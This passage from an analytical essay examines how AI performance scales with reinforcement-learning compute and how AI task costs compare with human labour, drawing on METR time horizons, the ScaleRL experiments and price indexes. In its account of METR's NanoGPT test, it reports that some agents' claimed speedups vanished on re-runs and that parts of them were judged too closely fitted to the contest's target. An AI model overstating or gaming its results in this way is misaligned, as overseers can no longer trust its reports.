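If horizons grow as the 0.454 power of effective compute, as they did for the Llama and Qwen models, 9x more pretraining compute would lengthen the horizon about 2.7 times, or 1.4 doublings. The switch to reasoning models would then account for about half the excess. If o1's gain also splits evenly between training and extended thinking, RL without extended thinking would account for about 0.7 of a doubling, or a quarter of the excess. Ord's comparison at equal token counts implies a smaller share.

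The switch to reasoning would explain the entire excess at Epoch AI's upper estimate of 100x and none of it at the lower estimate of 1x. The calculation also raises a gain measured on science questions to a power measured on models without reasoning.

The other half of the excess could come from the tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3, longer reasoning, training aimed at coding or better base models, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Even the quarter credited to extended thinking isn't due to inference compute alone, because RL taught the models to use long chains of thought well.

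## How performance rises with RL compute in published experiments

OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts have few points and no absolute compute figures, so they can't show whether the returns to RL stay steady or diminish. Since late 2025, several groups have published full training curves for smaller models. Most fit their curves with one of two formulas, which give nearly the same values over the measured range but very different ones beyond it.

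### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

The largest of these studies comes from researchers at Meta and several universities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on maths problems whose answers a program can check. As training went on, they tested each model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and they fitted this curve to the results:

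R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute spent so far, in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), and R(C) is the model's pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start of the curve.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches however long training continues. The most that RL can add is therefore A − R₀.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain.
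- B is the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81x when B is 1 and 9x when B is 2.

The formula describes one model training on one set of problems. If the developer changes either, training follows a different curve with its own ceiling.

### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems. They changed one feature of a standard method at a time and combined the best options, all of which already existed, into a recipe they call ScaleRL. In a typical run, the model generates attempts continuously on 64 chips while 16 others update it. The 64 chips switch to each new version immediately, so the model learns from attempts close to those it would make now. The recipe cuts off chains of thought that run too long and prompts the model for an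 answer. It skips problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because they give the model nothing to learn from, and it stops using a problem once the model solves it 90% of the time.

Seemingly minor details had large effects. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing any one part of the finished recipe barely changed the ceiling but usually slowed the climb toward it. For example, replacing ScaleRL's update rule with an older one lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so going from 10% to 90% of the gain would require multiplying compute by 12 instead of 9.

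Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with four published recipes, including DeepSeek's recipe for R1, which uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In this common RL algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. ScaleRL reached the highest ceiling of the five, 0.61. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts exceeded the length limit.

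Epoch AI relied on a comparison of this kind when it argued, in reply to Ord, that the RL slope has probably become steeper since o3. But frontier developers probably fixed instabilities like the one that spoiled the GRPO run long ago, so a comparison with a basic GRPO recipe overstates how much steeper their own curves could still become.

### How well early training predicted later results

In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run and gave a ceiling of 0.645, about where the pass rate levelled off. A power law of the kind researchers usually fit to pretraining, fitted to the same data, gave a ceiling of 1.0.

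The prediction was easier than it sounds because the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours, according to the fitted values for this run (C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and B of 1.70). The second half of the run took it to 98%, adding at most three points to the pass rate. The group's other successful predictions also started from about 90% of the gain. These experiments show that the curve is predictable once it has begun to flatten, but they provide little evidence that the ceiling can be predicted from the steep part.

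The ceiling itself moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the set-up.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Halfway point (C_mid, GPU-hours) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the differences in the table are probably real. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute. By the end of the longest run, more RL on the same model added almost nothing. On the fitted curve, doubling that run to 200,000 GPU-hours would add about one point. A developer could gain more by starting again with a bigger model or longer answers, but a bigger model needs more pretraining and longer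 answers take more compute at every use.

### A straight line with no ceiling

The rival formula is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic compute:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C / C_ref)

Here B_lin is the gain for each unit of log compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Ord assumed the same shape when he read slopes from the o1 charts. The linear trend can't continue forever, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but several groups have found that it fits well enough within their compute budgets.

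*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of research on scaling RL. When Meta announced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it included a chart showing that pass rates rose log-linearly with RL steps, both for single attempts and for at least one success in 16 attempts. Meta measured these rates on the training problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematical reasoning across model sizes, amounts of data and compute. Shen and colleagues (2026) relate the returns from RL to the amount of pretraining that came before it.

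An invented example shows why the choice of formula matters. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, has a ceiling of 0.6, and B = 1. The straight line in the table passes through the first three points of the S-curve.

| RL compute | S-shaped law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C_mid | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.596 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 × C_mid | 0.600 | 0.89 |

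Both laws would perfectly fit measurements at the first three compute levels, which span a hundredfold range. Between those levels, the laws differ by only about two points, which noise could easily hide. The next tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points under one law and three under the other.

For a developer whose RL compute already equals its pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Under the log-linear law, the developer pays more for the same gain as before, while under the S-shaped law it pays more for almost no gain and would have reason to stop well before it ran out of chips. In that second case, the catch-up argument would understate the slowdown, because it considers only how fast RL compute can grow.

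However, frontier developers move from one S-curve to another, because they keep adding problems and every new base model brings a new ceiling. A series of S-curves with rising ceilings could look like one straight line on a chart that spans several models. The o3 launch chart, which joins o1 to o3, could be an example.

### The two laws on the same training runs

Cheng and colleagues tested both formulas on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

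Over the first 200 steps, the laws were often almost indistinguishable, and each explained more than 99% of the variation in the average score. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on maths and code began to level off. On two sets of maths benchmarks and a planning benchmark, the S-curve fit its scores better, while the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

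Predictions held up well for mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning. That is a poor sign for forecasts of time horizons, since METR's tasks are mostly software work and planning helps with them. Khatri and colleagues predicted coding performance more successfully, but they trained on code and tested on held-out problems of the same kind, which is an easier test than a separate benchmark.

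Cheng and colleagues' fitted ceilings were much less stable than those of Khatri and colleagues. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the maths-only model's estimated ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, compared with 90% for the model that also trained on code. On a coding benchmark, the maths-only model's fitted halfway point was more than a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading any of these values as long-run limits. Their runs mostly stopped before the curve had flattened much, whereas Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves after most of the gain had occurred.

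Their log-linear slopes allow a rough check on Ord's reading of OpenAI's chart for o1, which was about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute. Converted to the same units, the slopes on the 2024 AIME exam are about 13 for the maths-only model and 22 for the other. On the 2025 exam they are about 9 and 11. These similar rates make Ord's reading more plausible, but they come from runs that cover a small range of compute, so they can't confirm that performance would keep rising at that rate over a 10,000x increase.

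### Dividing the compute

Two runs with the same compute can end up with quite different scores, depending on how the developer divides it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, a separate group from the one that trained Qwen3-14B, studied the compute used to generate attempts. They write the total number of attempts as a product:

C = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

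In one set of experiments, which used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three small open models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. A model given few attempts per problem improved quickly but plateaued early, while one given many started more slowly and kept improving for longer. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further gain. It leveled off sooner on very hard problems, where most of the extra attempts fail and the model learns nothing from them.

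A plateau can therefore come from dividing the budget poorly, and a developer could mistake it for the limit of RL. Khatri and colleagues saw little effect from varying the number of attempts per problem, but they tried only 8 to 32.

The number of training problems also limited the gains. With 6,000 problems, performance improved up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500 problems, performance peaked at 256 attempts, and at 512 the model overfitted and did worse on new problems. This supports the reader's suggestion to Ord that overfitting on a limited set of problems might explain part of RL's poor scaling, and Epoch AI's expectation that a larger and more varied supply of RL environments would raise the returns.

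Training only on very hard problems made the model much worse at easier ones. Using easy problems for half of the training set prevented most of that decline, with little loss of performance on hard problems. If something similar happens at larger scale, RL that concentrates on long, difficult tasks could lengthen the 50% horizon while limiting growth in the 80% horizon, which depends more on getting short tasks right.

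### Whether RL adds abilities or reweights existing ones

Epoch AI holds that RL has let models do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have let them do before. The competing view is that RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. If RL did only that, a developer could get the same results from the model without RL by letting it try many times and picking the successes.

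Researchers test whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve by measuring how many it solves at least once in N attempts. The published results conflict. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the RL-trained model solved more problems than the original when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had many. Liu and colleagues (2025) found in the ProRL study that long RL training did widen the range.

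Cheng and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts per problem from Qwen3-14B and from Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, before and after RL. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Both models trained only on maths, except in the CodeContests row, where Qwen also trained on code.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt, before and after RL | 1,024 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16 → 33 | 90 → 83 |
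| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12 → 24 | 77 → 83 |
| Qwen, CodeContests (programming) | 20 → 32 | 63 → 60 |
| Qwen, BoxNet (planning box moves) | 4 → 10 | 34 → 51 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18 → 21 | 67 → 60 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9 → 7 | 16 → 30 |

RL nearly always raised the score for a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts, RL raised some scores and lowered others, and the gains were largest on BoxNet, where the original models rarely succeeded. The AIME changes are too small to mean much. Each exam set has 30 problems, and the drop on AIME 2024 comes from two of them. The original model had solved one three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts.

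Success rates on individual problems changed far more. Gemma failed one BoxNet problem in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved it in 749 afterwards. The original Qwen model solved one programming problem 375 times, but the version trained on maths and code never solved it because every program it wrote ran too slowly.

The same data show roughly how much inference compute RL can replace. On both AIME exams and on BoxNet, one attempt by the maths-trained Qwen model did about as well as four attempts by the original model. This equivalence holds only if something can pick the correct answer out of the four. It no longer holds with hundreds of attempts, and on AIME 2024 the original model overtakes the trained one.

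To see what RL had changed, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort solutions to 240 problems by strategy. In 16 attempts per problem, the original Qwen model used 3.2 different strategies on average, and the RL-trained model used 2.7. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions followed a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at that problem. Some of these strategies may be new, though 16 attempts would usually miss a strategy that the original model uses once in 50.

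Cheng and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which RL can only make a fixed set of strategies more or less likely, yet the range of problems solved in 1,024 attempts can still widen or narrow. If RL raises the chance of a working strategy from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, although the model has learned no new strategy. Counting solved problems therefore can't settle the dispute over whether RL teaches new strategies.

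The distinction matters less for time horizons, because METR's curve depends on how often a model succeeds in a handful of attempts. A task that a model can do once in 10,000 tries counts as a failure on that measure, as it would for any paying user. Raising the success rate to 70% therefore creates a usable ability, whatever the mechanism.

### From pass rates to time horizons

None of these experiments measured a time horizon. They tested models mostly on short, self-contained problems, with answers of at most about 32,000 tokens, while METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on tasks with many steps and tools to future work. Whitfill and colleagues did measure a slope relating compute to horizons for Llama and Qwen models, but none of those models had reasoning training.

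The experiments are also small compared with what the largest labs can run. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for RL on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The 200,000-chip data centre where xAI trained Grok 4 uses that many in half an hour.

The S-shaped law and METR's curve are closely related, though, which shows what a forecast would need. On tasks that take a person time t, METR's formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. With a starting score of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the S-shaped law gives 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B). Setting the two equal gives

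h = t × (C / C_mid)^(B/β)

With a ceiling of 100%, the horizon would grow as a fixed power of RL compute, and a steady rise in compute would give a steady doubling time. With a ceiling A below 100%, the horizon for tasks of length t stops growing at t × (A / (1 − A))^(1/β). If the tasks take one hour, the ceiling is 0.6 and β is 1, the horizon never passes 90 minutes. Under the S-shaped law, horizons can keep lengthening only if developers keep raising the ceiling.

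Performance rises less steeply with RL compute at the frontier than in small runs. If B were 1.92, as in ScaleRL, and β were 1, the tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3 would have multiplied the horizon by more than 80. The horizon grew by less than a third of that factor over the whole span from GPT-4o to o3. A small model trained on a fixed set of maths problems improves fast and soon plateaus, while frontier RL covers far more kinds of task.

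*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint about where the ceiling comes from, though it tested two video games and no language models. The researchers enlarged the network as compute grew and measured skill with a version of chess's Elo ratings, which, like time horizons, have no upper limit. Ratings rose log-linearly with compute. A line fitted at small scale was still fairly close at 100 times the compute, overestimating the rating by about 80 points in both games.

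They doubt that one law can cover every RL environment, because in one game a larger network temporarily did worse than a smaller one. But their results suggest that the ceilings in the maths experiments may be due in large part to keeping the model and the problem set fixed.

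## Whether longer horizons cost more relative to human work

METR tries to find the longest tasks a model can do at any price, so it lets the model use more and more tokens until its results stop improving. A record time horizon therefore doesn't show whether the model did the work for less than a person would charge. If most of RL's benefit comes from longer chains of thought, as Ord argues, each new record could cost more relative to human labour than the last. AI systems would then become capable of long tasks well before it made economic sense to use them for those tasks.

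### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimated what models cost for each hour of human work they replace. It defines a model's hourly cost as what the model costs to run on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a model costs $20 to run on a task at its two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

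METR's total spending was no use for this, because METR sometimes keeps a model running long after it has stopped improving. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon that each of several models reaches at different levels of spending. Both axes are logarithmic. If c is the spending and h the horizon, the hourly cost is k = c / h, which gives

log h = log c − log k

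Each hourly cost therefore appears as a straight line with a slope of 1, with lower costs further left. The cost of human work closely follows such a line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curves for AI models rise more steeply at first and then flatten.

For each model, Ord drew the line of constant hourly cost that just touches its curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, where the model is cheapest per hour. The hourly cost falls until spending reaches that point, then rises because doubling the spending less than doubles the horizon. Ord also marked a saturation point, where the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot, so spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He accepts that the choice of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

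| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost | Share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 | 100% |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 290% |

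GPT-5's costs rise steeply near its limit. A 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task costs $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. The extra hour and a quarter adds $230, more than the engineer costs for that time. These are also costs per attempt, and a model fails half the time at its 50% horizon. If failures are easy to spot, a successful two-hour task takes two attempts on average, for a total of $480.

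The models' horizons differed by a factor of about 15, while their hourly costs at the sweet spot differed by a factor of 100. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that real-world use of AI agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

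### Why these hourly costs may be too high

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than models from Anthropic and xAI. METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from those of o1, and Ord suspects the true figures could be several times lower. Dividing all of GPT-5's costs by four would bring its two-hour tasks down to $30 an hour. They would still cost nine times as much per hour as its 45-minute tasks, because a lower price per token cuts the cost of every task by the same factor.

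A pricing error would distort the trend across models more, because o3 and GPT-5 had some of the longest horizons in the comparison, and overstating their costs would make long horizons look more expensive than they were. Ord checked a later chart, from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex, that uses tokens instead of dollars. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest was smaller there, but longer horizons still went with higher token use.

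Some curves also jump at the end because certain models don't submit an answer until they have almost used up their budget. These models must have been making progress while their curves looked flat, so it is hard to say where those curves saturate.

Dividing a budget by a horizon can also overstate the hourly cost. METR's chart counts a run as a failure if it hasn't finished within the budget, so the horizontal axis shows a spending limit rather than what the model typically spends. Suppose that raising the limit from $10 to $100 lets a model complete a few eight-hour tasks for $80 each, and that these successes raise its fitted horizon from one hour to two. Ord's method gives $100 divided by two hours, or $50 an hour, but the tasks that lengthened the horizon cost only $10 per human hour. This kind of error inflates the hourly costs near a model's limit, so the figures of $120 and $350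 are better read as upper estimates.

### Larger tasks and a larger share of the human cost

Total spending per task can rise quickly without AI becoming less competitive, as Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model may use more compute because it is doing a larger task, which would also have taken a person longer. It may also use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only this second kind of increase brings AI closer to being uneconomic, and it is the only one Greenblatt calls inference scaling.

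In the invented example below, a model that does four-hour tasks replaces one that does one-hour tasks for $6 each, and a person costs $120 an hour.

| Case | Task length | Model's cost | Person's cost | Model's share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| New model, larger task only | 4 hours | $24 | $480 | 5% |
| New model, larger share | 4 hours | $240 | $480 | 50% |

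Spending per task rises in both cases, but if it stays at 5% of the human price, the same step can be repeated. The next model would do 16-hour tasks for $96, compared with $1,920 for a person. If the percentage rises tenfold with each step, the same work would cost $9,600, five times the human price.

Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then much faster once the tasks approach the limit of its ability. He thinks a more capable model does short tasks a little more cheaply and stays in the proportional range for longer, and he suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. He allows for exceptions, such as the advances behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of which probably came from using far more compute relative to human cost. His charts illustrate this view with made-up data,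 so they are not evidence for it.

Ord's figures give some support to Greenblatt's account. A straight line between GPT-5's two points on the logarithmic chart puts its cost for 1.5-hour tasks at about $60 an hour, compared with $350 an hour for o3. GPT-5 came out four months after o3, and METR had estimated both models' prices from o1's, so a general overestimate would affect both. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-5 has a longer horizon than o3 and can do o3's hardest tasks for around a fifth of the cost.

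The two accounts agree that pushing a single model far past its sweet spot is expensive. Greenblatt guesses that in subjects where answers are easy to check, each doubling of the horizon may take about eight times the compute over a long stretch. GPT-5's two data points give a figure of nearly ten times. At eight times, the model's cost relative to a human's quadruples with each doubling, so a model that starts at 1% of the human cost would become more expensive than a person at the fourth doubling.

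A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether the cost per task doubles faster than the horizon does. Ord had framed the question the same way, noting that if horizons and costs both tripled every year, AI's price relative to human labour would stay the same. Checking this requires costs at each model's horizon, measured with the same tools and at real prices.

### The budget at which people overtake agents

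METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the person achieves more above it. To calculate it, METR needs to know how much the agent and the person would each improve the result at the same level of spending, as that spending rises.

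METR applied the measure to its test on the NanoGPT training contest. At $150 an hour, the 16 hours of work behind a one-percent speedup cost about $2,500. The six AI models started from the contest's March 2026 record, and their budgets had to cover both tokens and chips for experiments.

METR then re-ran the agents' claimed improvements, because training times vary from run to run. The re-runs showed no gain for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

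Claude Opus 4.8 ended about 1.5% ahead of the starting record, an improvement that would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. It made most of this gain with the first $3,300 it spent, and the thousands of dollars it spent afterwards added very little.

These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If human work on a one-percent speedup costs only $1,000, Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and considered the rest too brittle or too closely fitted to the contest's target.

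Inference was a small part of the cost. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips, which the agents probably used wastefully. METR expects that a more economical set-up would cut costs considerably but would not greatly change the expenditure horizons or the size of the largest speedup. Cheaper tokens would not fix the agents' shortage of good ideas.

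People don't have to pay for the flat part of an agent's curve, however. According to METR, a sensible buyer would switch from the agent to a person once an extra dollar brought more progress from the person. If an agent gained the first 1% for $500 and then slowed down, the buyer would save $2,000 and hand the problem to a human researcher. So the hourly cost at a model's full horizon, which worried Ord, is a poor guide to whether the model is worth using for part of a job.

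The test covers one problem and agents working alone. The starting record already included some improvements that AI had found, which leaves less for the next agent to find. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test the newest models of the time, including Claude Opus 5. The measure would stop working if agents became better value than people at every budget, since the agent and human curves would never cross. In that case, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same result.

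### What newer models gain from larger budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute directly tested whether newer models do better only because they use more compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and submit an answer many times. The table shows how much scores rose on five of the benchmarks when the token budget increased from the usual size, averaged over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

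| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
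| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a tenfold larger budget raised scores on these benchmarks by far less than the 30 points Ord read from OpenAI's chart for o1. Scores on the software benchmarks, which are closest to METR's suite, barely rose, although these benchmarks' usual budgets were already large. All ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

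McFadyen and colleagues then split the improvement between generations of models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model can solve in at least two of its attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, greater reliability on five, and greater efficiency on four. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to reach and reliability.

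Old and new models had the same token budgets in these comparisons, so larger budgets can't explain the gains. This favours Greenblatt's view that newer models can do larger tasks with similar effort. But it isn't decisive, because McFadyen and colleagues counted tokens, not dollars, and newer models may cost more per token. They also found that newer models benefit more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as budgets grew, while later ones generally kept improving. If that continues, the longest horizons will increasingly need large budgets, even though newer models do better than older ones at any given budget.

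### How quickly the price of a given ability falls

The cost of a record at launch matters less if the same ability soon becomes cheap. In an example Epoch AI gives from FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched that with about 5 million tokens on a low reasoning setting. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's rough range of five- to tenfold.

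Epoch AI imagines that the first AI system able to perfectly rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model does so at a price of $50,000. After two years, the price would be $500 if it fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if it fell fivefold a year. Part of the price decline may exist only on benchmarks, because smaller models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size also probably can't be capable general agents.

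Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) measured the decline across many more models in *The Price of Progress*. They combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and estimated how the cost of reaching a fixed score had changed among the models that offered the best value.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
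| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

The software estimate is the most relevant to time horizons but by far the least certain, because its interval includes a rise in cost. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell about 31x a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7x a year for the lowest-scoring group. The hardest abilities may therefore become cheaper especially quickly.

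Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3x to 18x a year. The two trends are compatible because a new record can need far more tokens than the old one. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the cost of the record rises tenfold.

Benchmark questions stay the same length, so this rise can't come from larger tasks in Greenblatt's sense. It is the kind of increase in spending relative to human cost that worries him, although each record-holder also answered questions that earlier models could not. The evidence on records is thin, with five to seven models per benchmark. Higher spending also accounted for much more of the progress in some subjects than in others. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, scores improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but the slowdown was much smaller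 on SWE-bench Verified and AIME. They suggest RL may explain the difference, by improving mathematics and coding without directly raising inference costs. That would be good news for time horizons, which are measured mostly on software tasks, but it conflicts with Ord's view that users pay for RL's gains mostly through longer answers.

### Price indexes for AI

Prices across the market don't necessarily fall as fast as costs for the best-value models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index, like those economists use for computers, from 21,024 posted prices and a measure of capability estimated from benchmark scores. Zhu found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

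A 40% yearly fall makes AI only about 1.7 times cheaper each year. This is much slower than Gundlach's figures, partly because the index covers the whole range of models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level of capability. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, and the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall faster than the index does. Prices per token also don't reflect changes in the number of tokens a task needs, which accounted for most of the saving in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example.

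An index of the price per completed task would capture both. Zhu's August 2026 version included one, but Zhu withdrew the result in November because the data didn't show whether the price had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had measured each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months, which hides any change in a model's own token use. Some versions of the index rose and others fell, and every confidence interval included zero change.

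Zhu also reports a much faster decline, estimated by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. They found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13x a year since 2023 for a buyer who chooses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or contradict this estimate.

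### A delay of months, under present trends

Cost currently looks like a delay for the longest tasks and not a barrier. If a model first does a task at m times the affordable price, and the cost of that ability falls f-fold a year, the wait in months is

12 × log m / log f

The table applies this to Epoch AI's range. It shows how long it takes until the AI system costs as much as a person, and until it costs a quarter as much. The lower threshold allows for failed attempts and for someone to check the work.

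| Cost at launch, relative to a person | Wait for the human price at 10x a year | Wait for the human price at 5x a year | Wait for a quarter of it at 10x a year | Wait for a quarter of it at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GPT-5 at two hours) | none | none | 7 months | 10 months |
| 3x (o3 at 1.5 hours) | 6 months | 8 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 10x | 12 months | 17 months | 19 months | 28 months |

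These waits are probably overestimated for GPT-5 and o3, because Ord may have overstated their costs. If costs fell only as fast as Zhu's index, the waits would be much longer, and a threefold excess would take more than two years to disappear. Tasks well within a model's horizon require no wait on Ord's figures, since GPT-5 did 45-minute tasks for about a tenth of the human price.

A constant wait would not slow the growth of affordable horizons. If each new record became affordable a year after launch, the affordable horizon would double as often as the record, one year behind it. Growth slows only if launch costs keep rising relative to human labour, because each record then takes longer to become affordable than the one before. If that ratio rises g-fold a year, the doubling time of the affordable horizon is longer than that of the record by a factor of

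1 + log g / log f

If records double every four months and the ratio triples each year (the low end of the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmark records), affordable horizons would double about every six months with costs falling 10x a year, or every seven months with costs falling 5x. That would cancel much of the speedup in horizons since 2023. But the comparison of o3 with GPT-5 suggests that the ratio fell between them, so launch costs may not be rising this way for time horizons.

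A shortage of chips could also limit the use of long horizons, even when each task is cheap compared with a person. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to late 2026. If capacity kept growing at that rate while horizons grew 10x a year and tokens grew in proportion to task length, the number of record-length tasks it could run would fall by more than half each year, unless models learned to do the same work with fewer tokens. Companies would then bid up the price of inference, and the five- to tenfold yearly price declines that keep the wait short would be harder to sustain.

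## How much room is left to scale reinforcement learning

How fast RL can still grow depends first on its current share of training compute. Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, a developer can expand it only about as fast as its total training compute, which comes from the same scarce chips that serve its users. Few developers publish RL's share, and those that do count it in different ways.

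### RL's share of training compute

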